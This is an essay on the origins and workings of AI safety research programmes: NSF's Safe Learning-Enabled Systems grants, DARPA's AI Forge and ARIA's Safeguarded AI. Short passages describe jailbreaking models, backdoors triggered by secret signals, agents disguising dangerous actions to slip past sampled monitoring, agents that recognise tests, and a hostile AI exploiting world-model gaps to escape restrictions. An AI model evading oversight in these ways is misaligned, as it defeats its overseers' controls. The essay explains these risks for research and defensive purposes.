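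Michael Littman, who directed one of the three NSF divisions behind the call, explained it to Federal News Network in terms close to those of the older engineering programmes. He compared safe software with safe bridges and aeroplanes, and said the challenge was to build software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt" to new data. DARPA had called this continual assurance in 2017. Littman's example of a failure was a facial recognition system trained on too many white faces, a familiar concern in fairness research.

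*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an NSF workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, similarly gives the safety of autonomous systems for control and robotics as the catalyst for the programme. Littman, Banerjee and Jie Yang, the fourth contact for the call, all took part, so some participants knew the programme's history. But the report came two years after the call, and most of the programme's grantees had backgrounds in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, so they may have described the origin most familiar to them.

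The way one sentence changed between documents supports this suspicion. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote that machine learning research should look beyond accuracy, speed and scalability. NSF applied almost the same list to AI systems in general. The workshop report repeats NSF's version but narrows it to the safety of "autonomous systems", meaning robots and vehicles.

The accounts are compatible if NSF and the donors wanted different things from the same programme. NSF could extend its work on cyber-physical systems to newer kinds of AI, and Open Philanthropy could get more academics to work on safety. The federal government's 2019 plan for AI research had already made safety one of its strategies and discussed badly specified goals and value alignment. An NSF official who wanted such a programme could therefore cite government policy as well as the AI safety literature.

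### Two exclusions

NSF ruled out proposals that would improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard measures such as accuracy. Members of the AI safety community noticed this at once, because many of them worry that safety research can speed up the development of dangerous AI, a side effect they call "capabilities externalities". The person who announced the call interpreted the rule as excluding research with large capabilities externalities.

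Another member of the community read it more narrowly and thought NSF had excluded only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent. On that reading, a tool for understanding models could still qualify even if it improved AI's capabilities more than its safety, and so could research that gave a model a better understanding of its own situation.

The narrower reading fits the text better. Suppose one team proposes to train a tumour detector on more scans so that it misses fewer tumours. NSF would reject the proposal because safety improves only through greater accuracy. Suppose a second team proposes a way to find and repair a model's hidden faults, and AI companies could use the same method to build more powerful models. This proposal would pass because NSF's rule concerns how a project makes a system safer, regardless of what else the method makes possible. The call even invites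 methods for "improving the performance" of systems by changing their internal logic, so the rule is very unlikely to have been meant to prevent gains in capability.

The rule may still have come from the community. Hendrycks and colleagues had limited their agenda to problems that greater capabilities would make worse, or that were otherwise likely to get harder, which excluded any problem that better performance alone would fix. NSF had a simpler reason to want the same restriction. It already ran a programme called Robust Intelligence for research on the core algorithms of AI, and without such a rule, researchers could have presented almost any project to improve a model's accuracy as safety research.

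The second exclusion, of research on securing systems against adversaries, departs from the paper. Hendrycks and his co-authors devoted half of their robustness chapter to attacks and connected them with alignment. An agent trying to get the highest score from a neural network that rates its behaviour has an incentive to find the network's mistakes, much as a human attacker would. It is unclear whether NSF would have counted such an agent as an adversary.

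Open Philanthropy and NSF could each have had reasons to leave attacks out. Open Philanthropy tries to fund work that others do not, and the appendix to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* rates adversarial robustness as the least neglected of its 12 problems and places it among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. NSF had other programmes for problems in AI and computer security, as Littman told Federal News Network, and agencies usually avoid paying for the same thing twice. At the 2025 workshop, however, one of the researchers' four working groups discussed attacks and defences, and *Science of Safe AI* includes resistance to adversaries in its definition of safety.

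### What the donors could shape

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had their best chance to influence the programme during the negotiation, before the call came out in February 2023. They could propose topics, object to wording or withhold the money. Afterwards they could only observe, and the reviews they saw didn't name the reviewers, which made it harder to pressure or reward a reviewer.

NSF barred the donors' employees from competing, but university researchers who already had grants from Open Philanthropy could compete like anyone else. Barring them too would have excluded some of the academics with the most experience in the subject.

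NSF also gave the donors access to the proposals and reviews, and promised to share the annual and final reports of the projects it funded. A foundation that makes its own grants could use this information to find promising researchers whom NSF had turned down, or to decide whether to fund another such programme. NSF required grantees to acknowledge both donors in their publications, so academics who had never heard of Open Philanthropy would see its name in AI safety papers.

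NSF published the rules for both rounds in the same document, so the donors could do little about the second round if they disliked the first round's winners.

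## What did the NSF programme pay for, and what came of it?

NSF (2023) announced the programme's first 11 awards, worth $10.9 million, on 31 October 2023. *NSF Selects Research Projects to Develop Secure AI Technologies* (Cooper, 2024) reports the same awards but is dated 28 June 2024, which makes them look eight months more recent than they are. Another copy of that article, at Executive Gov, places NSF's announcement on a Tuesday, but 28 June 2024 was a Friday. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reports that one of the winning teams had already started work in October 2023.

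NSF had planned to make up to nine awards a year and spend $10 million on them, but it slightly exceeded both figures. Eleven awards at the maximum of $800,000 for the smaller type would have cost $8.8 million, so at least three must have been of the larger type, worth up to $1.5 million.

### The first 11 projects

NSF gave a short summary of each project. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

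| Subject | Universities | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and vehicles | Princeton | Monitor robots and self-driving cars, and intervene when necessary |
| Robots and vehicles | Pennsylvania | Train robots under precise safety constraints |
| Robots and vehicles | Pennsylvania; Berkeley | Use what a machine meets after deployment to improve its design |
| Robots and vehicles | Illinois; South Carolina | Let machines adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles |
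| Robots and vehicles | Virginia | Find rare situations in which driving software fails, then repair it |
| Robots and vehicles | Nebraska-Lincoln; Augusta | Assess the safety of whole autonomous systems |
| Power systems | Virginia Tech; Berkeley | Keep power systems safe during rare events |
| Reinforcement learning theory | Michigan; Arizona State; Ohio State | Give safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error |
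| Unfamiliar data | Wisconsin–Madison | Detect inputs unlike those in the training data |
| Generative models | Harvard | Prove that systems such as ChatGPT keep to their intended behaviour |
| Generative models | UCLA; Illinois | Check and enforce safety constraints on AI that generates sequences |

Six of the 11 projects concern robots and vehicles, and the power project also involves keeping a physical system within safe limits. NSF mentioned generative AI in its announcement, but only two projects are mainly about it.

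Several teams continued work they had already begun. Naira Hovakimyan's team at Illinois and South Carolina set out to extend Simplex, which pairs a complex controller with a safe backup. Tucker reported for the University of Illinois that the new version would use data to estimate how uncertain the machine's perception is. It would also use Hovakimyan's established method for adapting to disturbances. The "tubes" in the project's title are bands around a planned path. If engineers can prove that a drone never strays more than 30 centimetres from its path, any path that would keep the drone more than 30 centimetres from every obstacle is safe. Hovakimyan hoped to experiment with electric cars and quadrotors by the third year.

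Rajeev Alur's team at the University of Pennsylvania began with how to tell a robot what counts as safe. A rule such as "Boil the water without spilling any" is useless unless the robot can recognise a spill. The team planned to write such rules in a formal logic and use pictures to show the robot what each term means. The robot would also estimate its own uncertainty and check its work as it went. Finally, the researchers would test it in a mock kitchen, in situations designed to make it fail. The four lead researchers already worked together at Penn's centre for trustworthy AI, which Alur directed.

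Their colleagues Nikolai Matni and George Pappas wanted to know which data help a machine learn most about safety. A four-legged robot learns little from walking on flat ground and much more from slipping on a patch of oil. Matni told Mallon that he was "okay with losing a few robots" if later ones succeeded. This is a sensible way to improve robots, but it depends on surviving the early failures, and the AI safety community worries most about accidents from which nobody could recover.

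The Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State project used distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole range of outcomes a behaviour can produce. Ordinary reinforcement learning is designed to find the behaviour with the highest average reward. Suppose a cautious driving style always earns 10 points, while a bold one earns 12 points on 99 trips in 100 and loses 88 points in a crash on the other. The bold style averages 11 points, so an algorithm that compares averages would select it. A distributional algorithm can reject it because of the crash.

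The two projects on generative models came closest to the safety community's concerns. Harvard's project title referred to generative AI safety in the "near and long term". NSF's summary of the UCLA and Illinois project mentioned aligning AI with "human values and societal norms", alongside preventing bias and discrimination. The programme's own description had not mentioned alignment.

### The second round

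The National Science Foundation accepted a second round of proposals until 16 January 2024. If it kept to its planned total of $20 million, it had about $9.1 million left for this round. The round's public records are more scattered, but they show a similar mix of robotics and newer kinds of AI.

Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech received $400,000 to make reinforcement learning safer. His algorithm uses a learned model of the world to predict how well a safe policy will work, then adjusts the machine's actions. For instance, a drone in a strong wind might change altitude without waiting for a human controller. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reports both this grant and $480,000 from the Army Research Office for his work on decisions in combat, so military funders were evidently still paying for closely related research.

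CPS-VO lists another award, number 2416835, which runs from October 2024 to September 2027. The team includes a Purdue specialist in programming tools and software safety.

At Illinois, Han Zhao and Tong Zhang received $800,000 to study large language models. According to *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024), they wanted measures of safety that a computer could calculate from a model's output, because human judges are slow and often disagree. They proposed measuring whether the model responds suitably to rare situations, gives consistent answers in similar contexts, and serves the user's objectives without misleading them.

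They used optimal transport, which measures the difference between two collections by the least effort needed to turn one into the other. Suppose researchers ask a model about a medicine ten times in each of two wordings. With the first wording, it answers "take with food" eight times and "take on an empty stomach" twice. With the second, it gives each answer five times. Turning the first collection into the second means changing three of the ten answers. If changing every answer counts as a distance of 1, the distance here is 0.3.

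A perfectly consistent model would score 0, but so would one that always gives the same wrong answer. Zhao and Zhang therefore also proposed comparing the output with documents from the internet. They called their third measure "alignment safety", using the term more narrowly than the AI safety community usually does. The measure mainly concerns false or misleading answers, so a model could score well on it while pursuing a hidden goal.

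### Papers from one award

NSF's public research repository lists several papers under award number 2417075. It doesn't name the programme behind the award, but the money probably came from the second round, because the number is close to that of the Purdue grant and the papers' subjects fit the call. Researchers often acknowledge several grants in one paper, so this award may have paid for only part of the work.

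In one of these papers, the researchers predict whether a group of machines will follow its safety rules in the next few moments. They use conformal prediction, which attaches a known error rate to the forecasts of any model, however unreliable. In a hypothetical example, a rule requires drones to stay at least 2 metres apart, and a neural network forecasts the smallest gap between them over the next ten seconds.

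- The researchers run 99 simulated flights and record how much the network overestimated the smallest gap on each.
- They sort the 99 errors by size. If new flights resemble the simulated ones, there is at least a 90% chance that the next error will be no larger than the 90th on the list.
- Suppose the 90th error is 0.8 metres and the network forecasts a gap of 3 metres. The monitor can then guarantee a gap of 2.2 metres with 90% probability, which satisfies the rule.

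Real flights never match simulated ones exactly. The researchers therefore assume a limit on the statistical distance between the two and make the monitor more cautious. Suppose no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between simulation and reality. The monitor must then aim for 95% in simulation to guarantee 90% in reality, so it uses the 95th error on the list. If that error is 1.2 metres, the guaranteed gap shrinks to 1.8 metres and the monitor should raise an alarm.

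The guarantee depends on choosing the right limit. If the probabilities can differ by 15 points, the same calculation guarantees only 80%. The method worked for groups of machines in a drone simulator. The researchers believe it is the first statistically valid method for such groups when conditions change after the design stage. But simulator tests can't show how engineers should choose the limit for real drones, particularly when they have few real flights to learn from.

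A related paper offers a formal language for writing the rules. Engineers can use it to require, for instance, that each drone senses at least two neighbours able to help with its task. Each machine checks the rule using only local information, so no central computer has to watch the group. The researchers tried the language on a bike-sharing system and a group of drones. Both papers extend older work on runtime monitoring to groups of machines.

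A third paper is closer to the AI safety community's interests. It concerns a model that generates images from text by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates this activity as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a long list, each representing one concept. Researchers at AI companies and in the safety community had popularised this technique as a way to understand language models.

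The researchers could predict the layout of the final picture surprisingly well before the model had finished its first step. They then changed the weights to test whether the concepts caused the layout. Changes in the early stages altered the composition. In the middle stages, changes could still alter the style but not the composition, and in the last stages they affected only small details of texture. NSF's call had asked for ways to inspect and change a system's internal logic, and this work is a good example. However, finding a picture's layout is much easier than finding a hidden goal, because anyone can check the answer against the finished picture.

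The fourth paper studies test-time training, in which a model adjusts itself to a task using the examples in the request. The researchers worked out mathematically when a single adjustment helps a simplified language-model architecture, including when the task differs from the training data. In their tests, a model that classifies rows in tables needed between a fifth and a third as many examples when it used the technique.

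Faster adaptation might make a system safer in unfamiliar conditions, but the researchers measured a gain in efficiency, not safety. NSF's rule against improving safety mainly through better performance applied only to proposals, not to what researchers published afterwards.

### The 2025 workshop

In February 2025 the grantees met at the University of Pennsylvania, partly to "broaden the scope of SLES" (the programme's initials), according to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. Alur also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models to complement the grantees' engineering backgrounds.

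About 80 people took part in the workshop. Nearly all of them worked at universities or for NSF, and a few came from NASA, IBM and the software company Galois. Nobody listed Open Philanthropy or a non-profit from the AI safety community as an affiliation. But at least four of the 16 works cited in the workshop report, *Science of Safe AI*, have authors with strong ties to that community. One is a paper on guaranteed safe AI whose first author, David Dalrymple, designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

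Participants used "safety" in three senses. Control engineers usually mean that a machine stays out of dangerous states, such as a drone hitting the ceiling. Security researchers mean that it resists attacks. Others added that people affected by a system must be able to understand its behaviour and limits, and they counted a correct prediction made for the wrong reasons as unsafe. One programme can easily fund all three kinds of work even if the teams have little to say to one another, which is partly why participants asked for shared benchmarks.

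The working group on attacks and defences, a subject NSF had excluded from its call, discussed users who trick a language model into ignoring its safeguards and attackers who steal private data or a model's parameters. Its members thought researchers had paid too little attention to corrupted training data in robots and in AI agents that use software tools. An attacker might, for example, train a robot to misbehave whenever it receives a secret signal. The group hoped that a better understanding of models' inner workings would help defenders, but warned that it would also help attackers, because someone who knows which circuits produce harmful behaviour can activate them as well as switch them off.

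The discussions brought the grantees closer to current AI systems, but left out some of the safety community's main questions. The working groups' summaries don't cover how people could supervise an AI system more capable than they are, or how to detect one that behaves well only during tests. They do mention catastrophic failures, though with examples such as a fleet of vehicles that all make the same unsafe decision.

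The participants also argued that governments should pay for safety research because companies find it hard to make money from safety. The argument is plausible, but many of the people making it depended on public grants.

No third round appears to have followed. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has archived the programme's page, and the programme's only call had two deadlines. GrantEngine, a private grants database, lists an award that seems to date from 2026, since NSF award numbers start with the financial year. The award, number 2612141, acknowledges the partnership with Open Philanthropy and pays for tests on small self-driving racing cars. But it ends in July 2027 and is worth at most $400,000, so it is more likely to be an existing grant than the result of an unannounced competition. NSF can issue a new number when a researcher takes a grant to another university.

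### AI Forge

NSF returned to AI safety in June 2026 with a different partner, DARPA, when the two agencies announced AI Forge. The programme funds university research on AI for national security, in collaboration with the US safety institute. It originated in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), control, and robustness against attacks.

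DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges, five for each of the three subjects. DARPA drew on conversations with the people who wrote the plan and on a January 2026 workshop, where eight leading AI companies met government officials, including the AI chiefs of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. NSF said that the agencies would revisit the challenges every six months.

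The challenges cover much that the 2023 call left out. DARPA wants tests that still work when an AI agent realises someone is testing it, and ways to look for deception. It also wants "scalable oversight" of scientific results that human experts find hard to judge. It separates badly specified goals from "goal misgeneralization", in which a system learns the wrong goal from its training, as with a travel assistant that always books flights to Boston.

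DARPA defines AI control broadly, as techniques for making AI systems reliably carry out human intentions, which includes much of what other people call alignment. One challenge fits the narrower meaning of control better, because it starts from the assumption that an agent may be untrustworthy. Researchers are to build a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can do and what information it can pass on.

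Checking every action in a sandbox could make an agent too slow to be useful. If each check takes two seconds, checking 10,000 actions takes more than five and a half hours. DARPA therefore suggests checking only high-stakes actions in advance and sampling or monitoring the rest. If 1% of the actions are high-stakes, the checks take a little over three minutes. This approach depends on sorting the actions correctly, because an agent that can disguise a dangerous action as a routine one avoids the advance check.

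These ideas reached a federal research agenda even though Open Philanthropy was not a sponsor. One likely route was through the AI companies at the workshop, some of which employ people from the safety community. Officials may also have reached similar conclusions because AI agents had become capable enough for military use. On the forum LessWrong, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* welcomed the programme as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems.

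But AI Forge has a different purpose from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. DARPA and NSF hope the research will help companies and federal agencies adopt AI faster. Erwin Gianchandani, an NSF assistant director, expected it to "propel advancements in AI capabilities". For one of the challenges, DARPA asks researchers to secure systems that keep learning from new data during a mission. It holds that the benefits of these systems outweigh their risks. Members of the safety community who worry that safety research may accelerate dangerous AI have more reason for concern about AI Forge than about the 2023 call.

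AI Forge awards are also shorter than those under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and larger for their length. In its request for information from universities, DARPA described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, gives a limit of $1.5 million per project for the first cycle. That equals the largest Safe Learning-Enabled Systems award, which a team could spread over four years. AI Forge also keeps cloud computing costs out of the main budget, which makes work on the most advanced models more practical for universities.

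Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, addressing a single challenge. A Governing Council invites some of the teams to a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the projects. This gives the sponsors a more direct part in selection than the donors had at NSF. The non-profit Riverside Research handles the paperwork and negotiates the contracts. Lead researchers must be American citizens or permanent residents and must spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. At the end, they demonstrate their results to the council.

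DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information. The platform's list of participating institutions includes 12 of the 15 that won money in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. By August 2026 the first cycle had closed to applicants, but the platform showed no active projects.

In late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges for a second cycle, in place of the original 15. They included a fourth subject, AI assurance, which covers checking scientific results beyond human expertise and deciding whether a system still deserves trust as conditions change. The page listed no awards and still gave 23 October as the publication date for the next schedule.

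## Where did ARIA's Safeguarded AI come from, and how is it meant to work?

Safeguarded AI has a clearer origin than the American programmes, because its author, David Dalrymple, published an outline of it more than a year before ARIA launched it. He posted the outline, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, on the forum LessWrong on 20 December 2022 and called it an early draft. In March 2024 he added a note that his ARIA thesis had made most of it out of date, though he still considered Safeguarded AI to be an open agency architecture.

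The name came from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology. He and Dalrymple were colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Drexler wanted people to get complicated work out of AI without building one powerful agent that plans the work, does it and reports on its own success. When a company builds a factory, different people design it, approve it, build it and audit the spending. Drexler thought AI systems should divide the roles similarly, and that merging them into "a single opaque process" would have major drawbacks and simplify nothing. Each role could still go to a very capable system.

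Dalrymple applied this to the AI safety community's question of how people could use AI to end the "acute risk period", when somebody might build an AI system that causes a catastrophe, without creating a worse danger. He proposed separating three jobs: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting. He pointed out that MuZero, a game-playing program with a similar separation, could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, so the separation need not make a system weaker.

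Dalrymple listed four assumptions behind the plan:

- People and AI systems can build a model of the world that is accurate enough to use and that human scientists still understand.
- People can find a list of measurable features of the future such that, if all of them stay near zero, an existential catastrophe is very unlikely.
- Computers will be able to check an AI system's behaviour against the model and the list, and soon enough to matter.
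- A time limit on the system's task can stop it from fixing the world's course permanently.

He thought all four assumptions were plausible. If one was false, he expected people to discover this before deployment, which would make the plan "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Critics have disputed the first three in particular.

### From the forum to ARIA

By April 2023, members of LessWrong were discussing a long explanation of "Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment". ARIA appointed Dalrymple, known as Davidad, as a programme director later that year. He was a software engineer who had worked at Twitter and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin.

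Dalrymple's "opportunity space", ARIA's term for the area a director picks, was Mathematics for Safe AI. He held a workshop in December 2023, published the first version of his programme thesis in February 2024 and then invited comments on it. ARIA planned to spend £59 million on the programme over four years, according to its launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). The first funding call offered £3.5 million of this for mathematical theory.

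Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, kept much of the structure of his forum post.

| Forum post, 2022 | Programme thesis, 2024 |
|---|---|
| AI "modellers" write models of the world, and people review them | AI systems help experts describe a system mathematically |
| AI "elicitors" help people state their wishes in a formal language | AI systems translate between ordinary and formal language |
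| Version control tracks changes to the models and to people's stated preferences | Version control tracks changes to world models and safety specifications |
| A verified simulator looks for ways in which a policy could go wrong | Checking software returns counterexamples when a proof fails |
| A solver proposes compromises between stakeholders, who then vote on deployment | Social scientists study how stakeholders can agree on risks and decide on deployment |

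The table is strong evidence that the agenda came from the AI safety community. Dalrymple wrote it for readers in that community who shared his worries, before he had any public money to spend. Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, also came from the community. According to the agency's page *Safeguarded AI*, she co-founded PIBBSS, an initiative that brings researchers from other disciplines to study AI risk.

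Dalrymple scaled the project down for ARIA. In the forum post he had imagined a system that might build infrastructure across the planet on behalf of humanity's representatives. At ARIA he promised a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He kept the original purpose, though, and hoped that such systems would eventually help defend humanity against "rogue AIs".

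Yoshua Bengio joined the programme as scientific director in August 2024. Three months earlier, he had published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, including Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark. The paper defined a family of approaches that includes Safeguarded AI.

Version 1.2 of the thesis, which appeared in the same month as Bengio's appointment, relaxed one of its requirements. Dalrymple had wanted proven limits on the probability of harm, but he now also accepted estimates that are guaranteed to become accurate only as the computer does more and more work. The change fit Bengio's long-standing work on neural networks that learn to approximate probabilities, and the thesis cites one of his papers on the subject. Bengio probably influenced the change, but Dalrymple attributed the revisions to public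 feedback and conversations with experts, without naming anyone.

### Older ideas and newer ones

Most of the technical ideas predate the AI safety community or were developed outside it. The thesis cites a version of the Simplex architecture, which includes a safe backup controller. It also cites a 2007 paper on "barrier certificates", which control engineers use to prove that a system will stay out of dangerous states. George Pappas, who co-wrote that paper, was among the first winners of the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants.

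Category theory, a branch of mathematics dating from the 1940s, studies how structures relate and combine. Dalrymple wanted to use it to join models from different fields. For example, a lockdown changes when people use electricity, so an epidemic model should be able to feed into a power grid model. Epidemiologists and electrical engineers use different kinds of equations, and the thesis lists more than a dozen kinds that a common language should cover.

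One piece of the mathematics, infra-Bayesianism, did come from the safety community. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it and published part of it on the Alignment Forum. It is a theory of how an agent should reason when it can't assign a single probability to every event. The agent instead works with a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. Dalrymple noted, however, that computer scientists had independently discovered much the same structure while studying how programs behave. In his forum post, he also traced related ideas to several earlier mathematicians. A government could therefore have found even this idea in an ordinary university.

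The community's contribution is easier to see in the design's purpose and how its parts fit together. Dalrymple expected AI systems to become more capable than people, and wanted to use them without trusting them. The AI systems would write the models and search for the proofs, while people and simple software checked the results. Assured Autonomy and the other earlier programmes aimed to make particular machines safe, not to end a period of global danger or change the incentives in a race to build advanced AI.

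### The world model and the specification

Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers an infinite range of conditions, because tests cover only the cases that evaluators try. Tests miss especially many cases with AI models, since users can build the models into larger programs that call them repeatedly.

The guarantee needs a world model, a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings and how they change. If the AI system will run a power grid, the world model covers power stations, cables, weather and demand. AI systems propose additions to the model, and human experts review these additions much as programmers review changes to each other's code.

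The world model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers may have enough records to say that a pump fails on one day in 1,000. They may be unable to estimate reliably how likely a new regulation is to change demand, and know only that demand will stay between two limits. Inventing a probability would make the guarantee look more precise than it is. Dalrymple therefore wanted to use probabilities where people have them and to prepare for the worst case elsewhere. The result is a set of possible models, each with its own probabilities.

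The specification states which outcomes are unacceptable. It has to refer to events in the world, because a rule about the AI system's output alone can't tell whether an instruction to open a valve is safe. As an illustration, Dalrymple gave a formula for harm that amounts to this:

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, and that person is unharmed if the AI does nothing) < 1/10,000

Both halves of the comparison use the same weather, equipment failures and other chance events, so a lightning strike that would have hit someone anyway doesn't count against the AI system.

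### The verifier and the proof certificate

The verifier's job is to establish the following guarantee:

For every *M* in 𝓜: P<sub>*M*</sub>(*π* violates *φ*) ≤ *p*

Here 𝓜 is the agreed set of world models, *M* is any one of them, *π* is the policy (the rule the AI system uses to choose its actions), *φ* is the specification and *p* is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. Averaging over the models would not be enough, because a policy could be safe in most of them and disastrous in one.

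A powerful AI system may be the best tool for finding a proof of such a statement, but people may not trust that system. A proof certificate lets them check the proof without trusting the system that found it. For example, it takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but if someone offers 83 and 97, anybody can confirm the answer with one multiplication, even if they don't trust the person who offered it. In Safeguarded AI, the AI system has to supply enough information for a small, simple program to confirm its proof, and engineers can verify that program in advance.

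A barrier certificate is one form this information could take. The AI system proposes a function *B* that gives every state of the world a number, which must be at least 0, and at least 1 if the state is dangerous. The checker confirms that, under the policy, the expected value of *B* never rises from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a dangerous state is then no greater than the value of *B* at the start. If *B* starts at 0.0001, the probability is at most 1 in 10,000. If it were higher, the dangerous outcomes alone would push the expected value above 0.0001. The check is the same however the AI system found *B*.

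*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models, specifications and methods of verification by strength, and Dalrymple used these rankings to set his targets. His highest target for verification, level 9, is a proven limit on the probability of a violation. At level 8, the computer estimates the probability with a known margin of error. At level 7, it combines its estimates with a determined search for the worst case. Including the lower levels makes the programme more practical, but even a determined search can miss the worst case. The word "guarantee" can therefore refer to anything from a proven limit to an estimate backed by a search.

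### The gatekeeper and its backup

The gatekeeper combines these parts with a procedure for deciding whether an AI system may act. Before deployment, the verifier accepts or rejects a policy. Dalrymple also wanted monitors like those in Assured Autonomy to check the proof's assumptions during operation and, in some designs, to verify individual decisions.

When a check fails, a backup policy takes over, as in Simplex. The backup performs worse than the main policy, but its guarantee is stronger and covers more situations. A power grid needs such a backup because something has to control it every second.

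This invented example uses simplified physics and made-up numbers. An AI system manages batteries that help keep a country's grid near its normal frequency of 50 hertz. When a power station fails, the frequency falls by 50 × *L* / (2 × *E*) hertz per second, where *L* is the missing power in gigawatts and *E* is the energy stored in spinning generators, in gigawatt-seconds. Other power stations take ten seconds to replace the missing power, so the batteries must supply it until then.

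- **World models:** *E* can be anything from 150 to 300. The frequency is at least 49.8 hertz before a failure. At most one power station fails in a day, with a probability of up to 5%, and removes up to 1.2 gigawatts. The batteries respond after one second in 99.9% of cases and after two seconds in the rest.
- **Specification:** The frequency never falls below 49.5 hertz.
- **Bound:** The probability of a violation is at most 1 in 10,000 per day.

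A cautious policy keeps 1.2 gigawatts of battery power in reserve. In the worst case, *E* is 150 and the frequency falls by 50 × 1.2 / 300 = 0.2 hertz per second. The fall stops at 49.6 hertz if the batteries respond after one second, and at 49.4 hertz if they take two. A violation therefore requires both a failure and a slow response. Its probability is at most 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000, so the verifier accepts the policy.

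Another policy makes more money by selling some of the reserve and keeping only 1 gigawatt. When the batteries respond, 0.2 gigawatts are still missing. With *E* at 150, the frequency falls by a further 50 × 0.2 / 300 ≈ 0.033 hertz per second for nine seconds and reaches 49.3 hertz. Every failure of the largest power station causes a violation, so the probability can be as high as 5%, 500 times the bound. The verifier rejects the policy and returns the case as a counterexample for further training. A tester who tried the policy only with *E* at 300 would have missed the problem, because the frequency would usually have stopped falling at 49.55 hertz.

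Suppose the operators deploy the cautious policy and *E* later drops to 140, outside the agreed range. The proof no longer applies, so the monitor switches control to the backup policy, which sells nothing and keeps 1.5 gigawatts in reserve. The backup's proof covers values of *E* down to 130. The backup costs more to run but gives the operators time to find out what has changed.

### The three technical areas

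Dalrymple divided the programme into technical areas and aimed each at a different kind of sceptic.

Technical Area 1, "Scaffolding", was for people who think nobody can formally define safety in the real world. Its researchers would create a language for writing world models and specifications, software to store them and check proofs, and an interface for experts who aren't mathematicians. Dalrymple also planned to fund two to four teams of social scientists to study how the people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks. Teams working on theory could change direction as often as every month, and he would judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work.

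Technical Area 2, "Machine Learning", was meant to show that a provably safe AI system could perform well enough to compete. Its researchers would adapt the most advanced AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train policies that are easy to verify. They would then demonstrate, in simulation, a controller that was safer and performed better than competing unverified controllers.

Dalrymple wanted a single British institution with excellent cybersecurity to do this work, mostly in secret. He warned that success could "substantially facilitate AI misuse", because a method that makes AI systems follow any specification would also work for one written by a dictator or a criminal. The institution would therefore need a diverse board to decide what to publish. Work on the scaffolding would instead be public and free to use, partly so that rival countries could one day check each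 other's certificates.

Technical Area 3, "Applications", addressed the suspicion that nobody would use such systems even if they worked. Two to four teams would each apply the tools in a particular industry. The launch statement gave the electricity grid, which cost Britain £7 billion to balance in 2022/23, as an example of where savings were possible. After feedback, Dalrymple moved the first applications call ahead of most of the others so that future users could influence the tools.

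### Errors in the world model

Many of the programme's critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification works on complete systems of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with perfect rules, Dickson argued, engineers would not have accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove much. Dickson was puzzled that prominent supporters of the approach had mostly dismissed limits engineers had known about for decades.

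Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic made a similar point about biology in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thought some verification proposals would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists still don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so they can't write a model that predicts every way a new molecule might harm someone.

Better-understood systems can also surprise their operators. In August 2019, Britain lost two large generators and many small ones almost simultaneously after a lightning strike, and more than a million customers lost power. If a world model of the grid had assumed that only one power station can fail at a time, as in the invented example, a proof based on it would have been correct but would not have covered these failures.

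*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a small error in the model weakens the guarantee without destroying it. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of departing from reality at each step, then it stays accurate for *n* steps, and the proof holds for those steps, with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

This reply works much better for short tasks than for long ones. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps in a day. If *ε* is one in a million, the model stays accurate for the whole day with a probability of about 92%. In the other 8% of cases, the proof no longer rules out an accident, though one would not always happen. That 8% is far above a bound of 1 in 10,000, which would require an *ε* of about one in a billion. Few models of anything outside a laboratory are that accurate, and it would be hard to show that one was.

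Dalrymple's other defence is to make the set of models large, so that it is more likely to include something close to the truth. This also matters if the AI system is hostile, because a system trying to escape its restrictions has a reason to look for places where the model differs from reality. According to a commenter on the forum post, Dalrymple hopes that for every trick an AI system might try, at least one model in the set would reveal it, and the policy would fail the check. The same commenter worried that an AI system capable of finding an acceptable policy would put "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. The set can't grow without limit, because a policy that must be safe in every imaginable world may be unable to do anything useful.

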